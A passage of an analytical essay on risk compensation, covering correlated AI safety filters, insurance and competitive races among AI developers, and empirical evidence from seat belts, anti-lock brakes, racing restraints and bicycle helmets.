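The correlation in the example is 0.64, but a correlation of only 0.1 would raise the share of dangerous actions that pass both filters from 1% to 1.9%. Testing each filter separately won't reveal the correlation, because each catches 90% either way. A deployer has to run both filters on the same dangerous actions and count how many pass both. *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* (Watson and Edwards, 1979) reported a similar problem in older industries, a general difficulty in assessing how shared failures affect safety systems.

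If behaviour stays the same, a second filter that misses the same things as the first is at worst useless. But it can increase harm if the deployer assumes that the two filters fail independently and delegates more work as a result. Suppose that 1,000 actions are dangerous and a single filter misses 100 of them. The deployer adds a second filter, expects only 10 to get past both, and decides to delegate five times as much work. It expects 50 harms, half as many as before, but gets about 338 because the filters miss many of the same actions.

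Human checkers can also rely on each other. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a theoretical paper that builds on Sagan, shows that free-riding can make a system with more backup less reliable. To see how this could happen, suppose checking costs a reviewer $1, a missed fault costs each reviewer $5, and anyone who checks finds the fault. A lone reviewer always checks. Two reviewers who can't agree on who should check will each skip it 20% of the time, because the expected loss from skipping (20% × $5) then equals the cost of checking. Both skip it 4% of the time, so adding the second reviewer raises the miss rate from zero to 4%.

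Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards, unlike the parts of a machine, affect each other's performance, and added that the same issue arises wherever people share safety-critical tasks. A larger team can also improve security, for instance by requiring two people to approve every sensitive action, which makes it harder for one careless or dishonest person to do damage. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. How strong these effects are among people who review AI systems depends on whether reviewers know about the other checks and whether missing a fault has consequences for them, both of which a deployer could find out.

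### When someone else pays for the accident

Insurance is the standard example of moral hazard. Suppose a deployer has a 10% chance of an incident that would cost it 100, and testing, at a cost of 3, would lower the chance to 5%. Without insurance, testing reduces the deployer's expected losses by 5, so the deployer tests. If a policy pays 80% of any loss for a fixed premium, testing saves the deployer only 1, so the deployer no longer tests.

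The insurer can restore the incentive by making the deployer bear more than 60% of any loss. It can also check that the deployer tests and cut the premium by 4, the amount testing saves the insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists both methods, along with refusing to cover companies that don't follow safety standards and refusing to pay after gross negligence. Insurers may also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules.

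This only makes the deployer as careful as it would have been without insurance. Insurance can make companies more careful than that only if something had already made them too careless. Trout's examples include being unable to pay for the damage they might cause, racing for market share, and having overconfident founders.

If the deployer in the example had assets of only 40, it could never pay more than that, so testing would save it just 2. Since testing costs 3, it wouldn't test even without insurance. An insurer that had to pay the full 100 would save 5 if the deployer tested, and could offer that as a discount. But the deployer wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily. Even at a fair price, it would pay 5 for the insurance and 3 for testing, compared with an average of 4 if it did neither.

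Trout likewise thinks that insurers could make developers of the most advanced AI systems more careful, but that this probably requires a legal mandate. The mandate should focus on catastrophes and encourage a specialised insurer, ideally one the developers jointly own. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, which did not fund the article but has an interest in its conclusion. Trout also reports opposing evidence that some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes to avoid liability.

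A filter supplier that promises to pay for any damage is in the same position as an insurer. If it can't see how much its customers test, it can't reward them for testing. Predicting whether such promises make deployers careless would require knowing who pays when an agent leaks or deletes data, whether that party can pay in full, and whether the price of coverage falls when a deployer tests more.

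### Rivals who use safety to go faster

Competition can lead companies to take more risk after a safety improvement. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe in which companies compete to build the most capable AI system. A company can gain performance by accepting a higher risk of disaster. After a safety breakthrough reaches all the companies, they give up less safety for the same gain in performance, and a company that doesn't take advantage of this may lose to one that does. The added risk can cancel the entire benefit of the breakthrough.

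As in Trammell's model, this happens only if the companies were holding back because of safety and can still increase performance. A large enough breakthrough still improves safety, because it takes cautious companies to the limit of what they can build. Total risk can rise above its original level only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins, which Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice. The model therefore makes an offset of up to 100% plausible, but gives little support to the fear that shared safety knowledge would raise total risk.

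Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when computing power, which companies need for both safety and performance, gets cheaper. In their model:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance grows. A company that doubles its compute for both safety and performance multiplies its safety by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, safety falls by about 16%, even though the company uses twice as much compute on it. Among identical rivals, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β, and otherwise raises it or leaves it unchanged. Jensen and colleagues checked this by solving the game numerically for many values, but did not prove it. Some safeguards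 resemble cheaper compute. A sandbox, for instance, lets a company test for dangerous behaviour, but also lets it try out new agents faster. Predicting the effect of such a safeguard would require knowing how quickly systems become harder to make safe as their performance grows.

The type of safety improvement also matters in a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two companies each choose how fast to develop, up to a top speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a slower speed, g. There is no danger as long as neither company gets ahead of safety knowledge. Once one does, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can happen at any time. Let h be the rate at which disasters then occur, which we can take as constant. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Starting level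 with each other and with safety knowledge, the companies can face three situations:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot sustain an agreement to keep pace with safety knowledge, because either would gain by racing.
- If h is between that value and (1 − g)α, they may keep pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and racing forever is not.

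With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If h is 0.6, companies can keep pace and face no risk if they expect each other to do so. A safeguard that halves h to 0.3 makes these companies race, which raises their risk of disaster in the first unit of time from zero to about 26%. If they were already racing, the same safeguard would lower that risk from about 45% to 26%. If faster safety research instead raises g to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing forever is no longer stable at h = 0.6.

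An external filter that makes a poorly understood AI system less dangerous is like a reduction in h, while research that helps companies understand their systems sooner is like an increase in g. The filter is therefore more likely than the research to start a race, but only if companies are currently keeping pace with safety knowledge. Anyone using this model to argue against filters would first have to establish that condition.

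Safety measures can also reduce risk without affecting the race much. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers an accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the pace of development. In the model, audits can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but each lab still gains as much from speeding up. If every lab had to use 25% of its compute for safety, instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. A rule on the pace of research that applied to all labs would lower it to 4.1%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario and assumed how much compute the labs put into the race.

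In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. That doesn't establish that they would use a new safeguard to go faster. For companies that sell AI agents, the effect of competition depends largely on whether they gain more customers with a slightly more capable or less restricted product than they lose after an incident. If they lose more, competition would encourage them to keep the added safety.

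## Crash records on seat belts and anti-lock brakes

In the models, the offset can be almost any size, so only measurement can show how large it usually is. Road safety has the longest record of such measurement, because police count crashes and governments introduced safety rules on known dates. Seat belts protect people during a crash, and most studies have found that they cause little or no extra risk-taking. Anti-lock brakes help drivers avoid a crash, but they have prevented fewer crashes than engineers expected, probably in part because of how drivers behave. Researchers still dispute both results.

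### Peltzman's projection

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Comparing deaths before and after these rules would not show whether they worked, because the death rate had already been falling for decades. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put the average fall at 3% a year between 1920 and 2010.

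Peltzman therefore estimated how many people would have died without the rules. Using data from 1947 to 1965, he related the death rate to income, alcohol consumption, the number of young drivers and other factors, and projected it into the years of regulation. The actual death rate was about the same as the projected one. The economist David Henderson recounts on Econlib that fewer people died in cars but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result Peltzman was most confident in, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

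These figures do not show how people drove. Peltzman was more cautious about driver behavior, and called the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking". More motorcyclists might have died because more people rode motorcycles. The projection is also sensitive to small errors. If the death rate would have fallen by 2% a year without regulation, but a researcher projects a fall of 3%, the projection is 7% too low after seven years. Rules that cut deaths by 7% would then appear to have had no effect.

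Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, examined Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and judged his conclusions unwarranted. Reanalysis revealed numerous errors in the data, and the model failed to predict death rates in years before regulation, although the method depends on predicting deaths in the absence of regulation. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, estimated the model again with richer data and found that the rules appeared to have saved many lives, with little or no sign that changes in driver behavior offset the benefit.

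### Watching people drive with and without belts

In *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, Lund and Zador (1984) observed drivers directly instead of relying on projections. They studied Newfoundland, Canada, where a new law raised belt use from 16% to 77% of drivers, and compared it with Nova Scotia, which had no such law and where belt use stayed the same. In both provinces, they measured speed, following distance, stopping at amber lights and left turns in front of oncoming traffic. The only difference they found was that Newfoundland drivers became slower on four-lane expressways after the law, relative to Nova Scotia drivers.

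About six in ten Newfoundland drivers had started wearing a belt, so a large change in their driving would have been easy to detect. If they had sped up by 5 km/h, the provincial average would have risen by 3 km/h. Lund and Zador concluded that risk compensation has no merit as an explanation of what happens to deaths after seat belt laws. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that people required by law to wear belts do not noticeably change these four behaviours. Roadside speed measurements would not reveal other responses, such as setting out in a snowstorm when a driver might have stayed at home without a belt.

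Experiments in which the same person drives with and without a belt have given less reassuring results. Janssen (1994), in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*, investigated why a Dutch belt law had reduced deaths by less than expected. People who did not normally wear belts drove an instrumented car along a motorway once with a belt and once without, while habitual wearers always wore theirs. The drivers also made a double lane change and braked in front of a fixed obstacle. The people who did not normally wear belts drove faster and less carefully when belted.

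*Driving safety and safety engineering*, an American experiment, suggests why study design matters. It reports no difference between separate groups of belted and unbelted drivers, but people who switched from no belt to a belt sped up more than people who switched the other way or did not switch at all. They may have been responding to the contrast, which would fade once wearing a belt became a habit. Henderson describes a similar response in reverse, when he slowed from about 65 or 70 mph to 55 after his seven-year-old daughter unfastened her belt to reach a book.

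Even the short-term effect is uncertain. Evans's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* cites a test-track study in which putting on or taking off a belt made no systematic difference to speed. Evans judged that the offset for belts lies between about −20% and 10%, and thought a slightly negative figure more likely than a positive one, possibly because fastening a belt reminds people that they might crash.

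### Who buckles up first

Careful people are more likely to wear belts. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) reports that unbelted drivers on a Detroit freeway followed the car ahead more closely than belted drivers did. Simply comparing the two groups' death rates would therefore overstate how much belts protect, because some of the difference would be due to the wearers' caution.

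A belt law can also save fewer lives than expected even if nobody drives differently. *Seat belts effectiveness mandatory use requirements* notes that the drivers who take the most risks and have the most accidents are the last to comply. Suppose that 100 unbelted drivers die each year, 30 from the more cautious half of the population and 70 from the more reckless half, and that a belt halves the risk of death. If the law persuades only the cautious half, it saves 15 lives. An official who assumed that all drivers were equally at risk would have expected it to save 25, and might wrongly conclude that riskier driving had offset 40% of the benefit. *Seat belt wearing and driving behaviour*, the Dutch report behind Janssen's article, calls this explanation "selective recruitment" and treats it as an alternative to the explanation that drivers change their behaviour.

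Deaths outside cars help separate the two explanations, because a belt cannot protect a pedestrian. In 1981, while Britain was considering a belt law, the geographer John Adams compared countries with and without such laws and found no convincing evidence that the laws reduced deaths. He suggested that some injuries had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and other road users. After Britain passed its law, he argued that belts might not explain the fall in deaths, because breath tests for alcohol had begun at the same time. This objection is reasonable, and it applies to any before-and-after study of one country, including those that appear to support him. For example, Harvey and Durbin (1986) found that deaths outside cars rose after the British law, but other changes at the time could have contributed.

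### How state laws help to isolate the effect of belts

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) offers a better test because American states introduced belt laws in different years. It combines roadside counts of belt use from 1983 to 1997 with records of about 35,000 deaths a year inside cars and 5,000 outside them.

In a simple comparison, deaths per mile were 0.11% higher inside cars and 0.16% higher outside them where belt use was 1% higher. The more plausible explanation is that people buckle up where driving is dangerous, for example because of bad weather or poor roads, which makes belts look worse than they are. Risk compensation could explain the additional deaths outside cars, but it would explain those inside only if belts endangered the people wearing them. The comparison is also biased in favor of belts because the people who wear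 them are more cautious.

Cohen and Einav dealt with both biases in two steps. First, they removed permanent differences between states and changes that affected the whole country in a given year. Then they used only the variation in belt use that the laws could explain. Primary enforcement laws, which let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, raised use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary enforcement laws, which let police fine only drivers they had already stopped for something else, raised it by about 11. The timing of these laws depended largely on political agendas. If that timing was unrelated to changes in road danger or in drivers' caution, the jump in belt use can show the effect of belts themselves.

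With this method, a 1% increase in belt use reduced deaths inside cars by 0.13%. Deaths outside cars fell by 0.04%, which was not statistically significant. The number of accidents, which Cohen and Einav could check for only 17 states, did not change significantly either. They also found no sign that the benefit differed for people who started wearing belts later, who tend to be riskier drivers.

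The result for people outside cars is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.28% fall to a 0.20% rise. If the upper figure is right and riskier driving raised everyone's danger by the same 0.20%, belts would have reduced deaths inside cars by about 0.33% had driving stayed the same, instead of 0.13%. Riskier driving would then have offset about 60% of the benefit. The study is therefore strong evidence against a complete offset, but not against a large one.

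In one version of their analysis, Cohen and Einav also found that deaths outside cars rose by about 9% after states introduced laws with primary enforcement. They could not explain the rise, which disappeared in another version. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original results and extended them to 2019. With the additional years, the rise was no longer statistically significant, and their main estimates showed no change in deaths outside cars. But when they gave more weight to populous states, three of four versions showed more such deaths after states upgraded from secondary to primary enforcement. Some risk compensation therefore remains possible, although a few positive results are unsurprising when researchers try so many versions.

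The extra years also allow a test of Wilde's theory, which implies that the benefit of a belt law fades as drivers adjust. Anderson and colleagues found that deaths inside cars fell by about 5% in the year a primary law took effect, and by 8% to 9% after four or more years.

### The gap between crash tests and road deaths

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government estimated 5,536. They traced the difference to the government's reliance on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, who are not typical of drivers on the road. If the government's figure were instead taken as the expected benefit, the gap would imply that riskier driving cancelled 46% to 73% of it.

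Crash tests and studies of police reports suggest that seat belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%, whereas studies of whole states give figures of around 10%. Maheshri and Winston argue that the first two methods don't account for changes in the number of crashes. They are right in principle. If belts halved the chance of dying in a crash but people crashed twice as often, police reports would show a 50% benefit even though just as many people died.

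The larger figures, however, measure how much a belt protects a person who wears it, while the smaller ones measure the change in deaths across a whole state when only some people buckle up. Before the laws, average belt use was 31%, and a primary law would have raised it to about 53%. If a belt reduces the risk of death by 45% and nobody drives differently, that increase should cut deaths inside cars by about 11.5%. Anderson and colleagues found a fall of 5% to 9%, which is roughly a fifth to three-fifths less than expected. Selective recruitment and riskier driving could both contribute to the shortfall, but selective recruitment probably contributes more, since deaths outside cars did not consistently rise.

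### Munich's taxis and anti-lock brakes

An anti-lock braking system (ABS) rapidly releases and reapplies the brakes so that the wheels keep turning during a hard stop. The driver can then steer while braking and usually stops sooner on a wet road. After ABS performed well on test tracks, a study of German crash records predicted that fitting it to every car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes.

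German insurers found that cars with ABS crashed more often than similar cars without it, perhaps because riskier drivers bought them. To test whether ABS itself leads drivers to take more risk, researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without it, so drivers' choice of car could not explain any difference.

The two groups of taxi drivers had about the same number of crashes, so the offset by that measure was around 100%. Drivers with ABS had fewer crashes of some types and more of others. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, a paper on the trial, lists six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how well ABS protected them in certain conditions. Drivers with ABS seem to have reduced their care on snow and ice by more than the better brakes justified. But Evans notes that the extra crashes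 were less severe than the ones ABS prevented, so total harm probably fell.

The trial is the best evidence that drivers cancel the benefit of better brakes by taking more risks, but it has limits. Crashes are rare, and a study needs at least 800 in each group to distinguish a 10% reduction from chance. The researchers collected accident data in 1981–83 and data on behaviour and attitudes in 1985–86, so they did not observe how drivers behaved before the crashes they counted. Taxi drivers also have more reason than most people to save time.

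In a later study, researchers observed taxis on their way to an airport and questioned the drivers on arrival. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* reports that taxis with ABS followed the car ahead more closely. They did not go faster, but heavy traffic may have prevented that. Unlike in Munich, the cars were not assigned at random. Some other differences between the groups disappeared once the researchers controlled for the drivers' backgrounds and other features of the cars.

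### Fewer collisions, more cars leaving the road

General Motors made anti-lock brakes (ABS) standard on seven models in 1992. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998), Evans compared those cars with the 1991 versions, which did not have ABS. In Texas, 15.7% of the crashes involving ABS cars happened on wet roads, compared with 20% for the older versions. Brakes did not explain all of that difference, because other 1992 models also had relatively fewer wet-road crashes than their 1991 versions. After adjusting for this, Evans estimated that ABS reduced the risk of crashing on wet roads by 18% in Texas and 10% across five states.

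The estimate assumes that ABS did not affect crashes on dry roads. If drivers with ABS took more risks there, a smaller share of their crashes would be on wet roads even if the brakes prevented none. Evans also found that with ABS, pedestrian crashes were 22% less common relative to other crashes, but rollovers were 39% more common. On wet roads, drivers with ABS were 32% less likely to hit the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. They could be hit from behind more often without taking more risks, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react.

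Other studies found a similar trade-off. In a frequently quoted result from 2004, ABS reduced crashes between vehicles by 18% but increased run-off-road crashes by 35%. With those figures, the total falls only if crashes between vehicles originally made up more than about two-thirds of the two types combined. Even then, harm could rise, because cars that leave the road often crash severely. *Effectiveness of ABS and Vehicle Stability Control Systems* (Burton, Delaney and colleagues, 2004) reviewed earlier American studies with the same pattern. In one, fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 28%. In another, fatal multi-vehicle crashes fell by 5%, while fatal single-vehicle crashes rose by 17%. The paper's own analysis of Australian crashes produced no statistically significant results.

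Insurance records suggest that the gains and losses from ABS may cancel out. Evans cites Canadian data in which drivers with ABS made 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% larger, so the total cost of claims was almost unchanged (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00). An American insurance study found no change in the number or severity of crashes.

Risk compensation is only one possible reason for these disappointing results, because crashes could also have increased without anyone deciding to take more risk. Burton and colleagues discuss drivers who used ABS incorrectly, for instance by lifting their foot off the brake when the system activated. ABS may also have sent some cars off the road by letting drivers steer during a hard stop, since a car with locked wheels slides straight on even if the driver swerves. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men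 and women driving ABS cars, even when they knew about the system. It suggested that some drivers had trouble benefiting from ABS, possibly because they could not press the pedal hard enough.

### Following drivers who changed cars

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) tried to separate the effect of safety equipment from the type of person who buys it. According to Purdue News, they followed 1,307 drivers from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag and 270 who switched to one with ABS. Many others never acquired either and were the comparison group. The researchers concluded that riskier driving offset the benefits of both devices.

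Following the same drivers over time is better than comparing different drivers, but drivers still choose when to change cars. Someone who takes a job farther away might buy a new car and start driving on busier roads in the same month. Only 16 of the 614 accidents in the sample caused injuries, far too few to show whether serious harm rose or fell. The researchers cited a nationwide increase in deaths per mile in 2005 as support for their findings, but one year's increase could have many causes.

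Their result for airbags is also surprising, because airbags, like belts, protect people only after a crash has begun. The airport study supports the idea that drivers compensate more for ABS than for airbags. The two studies' results for airbags differ, but both studies suggest that drivers respond to ABS.

Results for motorcycles are more encouraging. In 2010 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that motorcycles with ABS were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash than the same models without it. If ABS caused the whole difference, any extra risk riders took fell far short of cancelling its benefit. A motorcycle usually falls over when a wheel locks, so ABS may protect riders much more than it protects car drivers, and a similar change in behaviour would then cancel a smaller share of the benefit. But riders who pay extra for ABS may also be more careful, which would make the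 benefit look larger than it is. Burton and colleagues had earlier noted suggestions that ABS made motorcyclists overconfident, but they had little crash data to test them.

### More crashes and fewer injuries in NASCAR

Some of the clearest evidence of compensation comes from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, which required drivers to wear a restraint that stops the head from snapping forward in a crash. In a 2010 study that Econlib quotes, Pope and Tollison found that the rule "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" but increased the number of accidents per race.

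Drivers' response to a safety measure is easier to detect in racing, because officials record every race and all the drivers do the same job. A before-and-after comparison still cannot rule out the effects of other changes to the cars, tracks or rules. If the restraint did cause the extra accidents, drivers compensated strongly, but this offset almost none of the reduction in their own serious injuries, because so few of those injuries remained. The extra accidents still wreck cars and could injure people who do not wear the restraint. NASCAR is therefore a strong example of changed behaviour, though it gives only weak support to the idea that a safety measure can backfire.

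The restraint also shows that people can respond to equipment that only makes a crash less harmful. Racing drivers have an unusually strong motive to drive faster when they are better protected, and more reason than most people to think about dying. Evans calculated that drivers in the Indianapolis 500, another American race, had historically died at 1,400 times the rate per mile of ordinary drivers.

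### Why drivers respond more to brakes than to belts

Drivers with better brakes feel the car stop sooner every time they slow down, and they can immediately use the difference to follow more closely or brake later. A seat belt does not make a car easier to control, and most people never find out how well theirs would work in a crash. Evans concluded that drivers are very likely to respond to changes they can feel, such as better brakes, tyres or headlights. He knew of no safety change invisible to drivers that had produced a measurable response.

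An experiment by Evans and Herman (1976) shows how precisely people can adapt to what they feel. Drivers sat in a stationary car and decided when it was too late to cross in front of an approaching one. The experimenters switched the drivers' car between strong and weak acceleration and let them practise with each setting. Strong acceleration gave the drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they used 0.37 seconds of it (74%) by accepting smaller gaps. This does not necessarily mean they lost 74% of the reduction in crashes. In a Swedish study, drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than drivers without them but still kept a larger safety margin.

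A rational driver who felt nothing would also respond less to seat belts than to anti-lock brakes. A crash can bring repair bills, lost time, higher insurance premiums and prosecution as well as injury. Suppose the risk of death makes up a third of what a driver stands to lose. A belt that halves that risk reduces the driver's expected loss by only a sixth, while a braking system that prevents half of all crashes reduces it by half. The belt therefore gives the driver much less reason to speed up.

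Evans added that people pay more attention to how likely an unpleasant outcome is than to how unpleasant it would be. The prospect of a $20 fine affects speeds more than the remote chance of death does. He accepted that this could change if death seemed likely enough, as in a car loaded with dynamite that would explode at the slightest impact. The NASCAR result fits that exception.

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to spin. Like anti-lock brakes, it helps drivers avoid crashes, but drivers usually don't notice it. In 2004 Burton and colleagues described the evidence as inconclusive but promising, with reports of about 20% greater safety overall. If later studies confirmed benefits of that size, they would suggest that whether drivers feel a device working in everyday use matters more than whether it acts before or during a crash.

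### How large is the offset usually?

The table gives rough estimates for the main cases. They are judgements based on the studies above, because few researchers measured the expected benefit, the change in behaviour and the total harm together.

| Safety measure | Outcome | Likely offset | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Deaths | Near 0% | The state data allow up to about 60% |
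| ABS in cars | Number of crashes | Up to about 100% | Misuse of the brakes may explain part of it |
| ABS in cars | Total harm | Between 0% and 100% | Crashes that leave the road can be severe |
| ABS on motorcycles | Fatal crashes | Probably well below 100% | Careful riders may choose ABS |
| NASCAR head restraints | Serious injuries to drivers | Near 0% | Other changes in racing |

Later research on many kinds of safety measures has generally found that riskier behavior offsets some of the direct benefit, but less than half. An offset between 0% and 50% is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for a new measure about which nothing else is known. The estimate should be higher if people can feel the measure working and gain a lot from taking more risk, and lower if they rarely notice it. Peltzman's figure of nearly 100% is possible, as the Munich crash counts show, but it is a poor guide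 to safety measures in general.

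## Experiments with helmets and other protective equipment

Crash records rarely show how the same driver would have behaved without a seat belt or better brakes. Experiments can address this by assigning the equipment at random, as the Munich taxi trial did, but they are usually less realistic. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues note in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019) that researchers often consider it unethical to decide at random who cycles without a helmet. Most experiments therefore use short rides, games or simulations in which a mistake does little harm. This can distort the results in either direction. People may take risks they would avoid if they could get hurt, or they may feel safe with or without the equipment, which would hide an effect that appears only when the danger is real.

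People arguing about helmets also mix up three claims: that wearers take more risk, that other people take more risk around wearers, and that helmet laws change who cycles. Any of these could be true without the others.

### Downhill with and without a helmet

Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, asked 35 volunteers in Oslo to cycle 0.4 km downhill twice, once with a helmet and once without. People who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it and reported feeling more at risk. People who didn't normally wear one rode at about the same speed both times and felt equally safe. Heart-rate variability, which the researchers measured as a possible physical sign of felt risk, did not change in either group. In 2013, Fyhri and Phillips found the same difference in speed between the two groups among 27 cyclists who rode with one hand.

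Phillips and colleagues thought that habitual wearers might be compensating for their helmets by riding faster, and saw some reason for caution about helmet laws. Esmaeilikia and colleagues object that risk compensation means speeding up after putting a helmet on, whereas these cyclists slowed down after taking one off. This objection is logically weak because each cyclist rode both with and without a helmet, so "slower without" and "faster with" describe the same difference.

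Cyclists in Oslo who usually wore a helmet were not used to riding without one, so they may have been reacting to the loss of something familiar. A helmet law mostly affects people who don't already wear helmets, and in Oslo those people did not speed up when they wore one.

Cyclists might start to ride faster once they are used to a helmet. Sundfør, Fyhri and colleagues (2016), in *Still no risk compensation for bicycle helmets*, tested this with cyclists who did not routinely wear one. The cyclists rode a test hill with and without a helmet, wore helmets on a set route, and returned to the hill after one and a half to two hours. The study found no increase in speed beyond the effect of having ridden the hill before. This makes it unlikely that cyclists adapt quickly, but two hours is too short to form a habit. The Oslo groups were also so small that a slight increase in speed could have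 gone undetected.

### A helmet in a gambling game

*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reports the best-known experiment suggesting that protective equipment leads people to take more risk. The experimenters told 80 people that a device on their heads would track their eye movements, and randomly assigned them to wear it on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Participants then inflated balloons on a computer screen. Each pump earned pretend money, but every balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps, and participants lost the money from any balloon they burst. On balloons that did not burst, helmet wearers averaged 40.4 pumps and cap wearers 31.1.

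A helmet offers no protection against losing pretend money, and the experimenters had not described it as safety equipment, so the effect, if real, is not risk compensation. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet reminded people of safety and made them bolder in general. If so, protective equipment might encourage risks that it does nothing to reduce. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking* describes two large repeat experiments, with 1,104 people in all, that failed to reproduce a similar claimed effect, that reminders of God make people take more risks.

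The helmet wearers took more risk, but not recklessly. If we treat the averages as the number of pumps each group aimed for, the helmet wearers had a 32% chance of bursting each balloon, compared with 24% for the other group, but their expected winnings per balloon were about 18% higher. The most profitable strategy is to stop at 64 pumps, so both groups were too cautious, though the helmet wearers were less so.

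Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, doubt that the helmet caused the difference. The experimenters knew the purpose of the study and spent some time adjusting the equipment on each person's head, so they could have unintentionally conveyed what they expected. If the participants were students at the same university, some may have heard of its well-publicised helmet research. Radun and Lajunen also point out that the groups differed even more on a questionnaire about sensation seeking, which is supposed to measure a lasting personality trait. Chance may therefore have put more thrill-seekers in the helmet group, but there are no earlier scores to check this against because participants filled in the questionnaire only after the helmet or cap was on.

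Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to replicate the result with 40 people and a different game. In each round, players chose between a gamble that paid either 11 cents or nothing and a safer one, such as a gamble that paid either 5 or 6 cents. All the gambles paid 5.5 cents on average. The helmet group did not take more risk overall, score higher on sensation seeking or report feeling more secure. However, they chose the riskiest gamble about half the time regardless of the alternative, while the other group chose it less often as the alternative got safer. When the alternative was the safest gamble, helmet wearers chose the riskiest one 49% of the time and the others 26%.

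The helmet group chose each option about half the time, which Schmidt and colleagues call indifference to risk. That pattern would fit people who care only about average winnings, but also people who have stopped paying attention. Schmidt and colleagues argue against inattention because the helmet group rated the safest gamble less favourably. They also found that the helmet group had weaker brain activity of a kind associated with self-control, although it did not predict who made risky choices. Only the helmet group wore a shower cap and a helmet on top of the electrodes, so discomfort could have affected the results. Together, the two experiments give little reason to expect that wearing a helmet makes people bolder about unrelated risks.

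### Eighteen studies against and two for

Esmaeilikia and colleagues found 23 studies that examined the link between helmet use and risky behaviour. Eighteen did not support the hypothesis that helmets lead cyclists to take more risk, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten of the studies, helmeted cyclists behaved more safely than those without helmets. In Spanish crash records, for example, cyclists who had broken a traffic rule were less likely to be wearing a helmet.

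The count is not decisive, partly because most of the eight survey studies and eight crash-record studies compared people who wore helmets with people who did not. If cautious people prefer helmets, wearers could ride a little faster because of the helmet and still be safer cyclists than non-wearers. Only three studies, all in Norway, observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. The reviewers counted all three as unsupportive, including the two in which habitual wearers rode faster with a helmet. A reader who rejects their argument about direction might call those two mixed, which would change the count to 16 against, five mixed and two for.

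The two supportive studies are also weak evidence. One used the balloon game and the other measured what drivers did, so no study in the review clearly showed that putting on a helmet makes a new wearer ride more dangerously.

Helmets can also look worse than they are when cyclists choose whether to wear one. Schleinitz, Petzoldt and Gehlert (2018), in *Risk compensation*, recorded cyclists in Germany on their ordinary trips and found no link between helmets and speed once they accounted for trip length. *Risk compensation* suggests that people who expect to ride fast put on a helmet because they know this is dangerous. Under risk compensation, wearing the helmet would instead lead them to ride faster.

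In a Bordeaux study, researchers randomly chose which cyclists borrowing bicycles would also get a free helmet. In a later analysis, men who wore helmets averaged 19.2 km/h and men who did not averaged 16.8 km/h, though the difference appeared only in places where cyclists were generally slow. This comparison lost the benefit of random assignment because the cyclists chose whether to wear the helmets they were given. Comparing everyone who received a helmet with everyone who did not would have avoided this problem, but so few cyclists wore helmets that any effect would have been hard to see.

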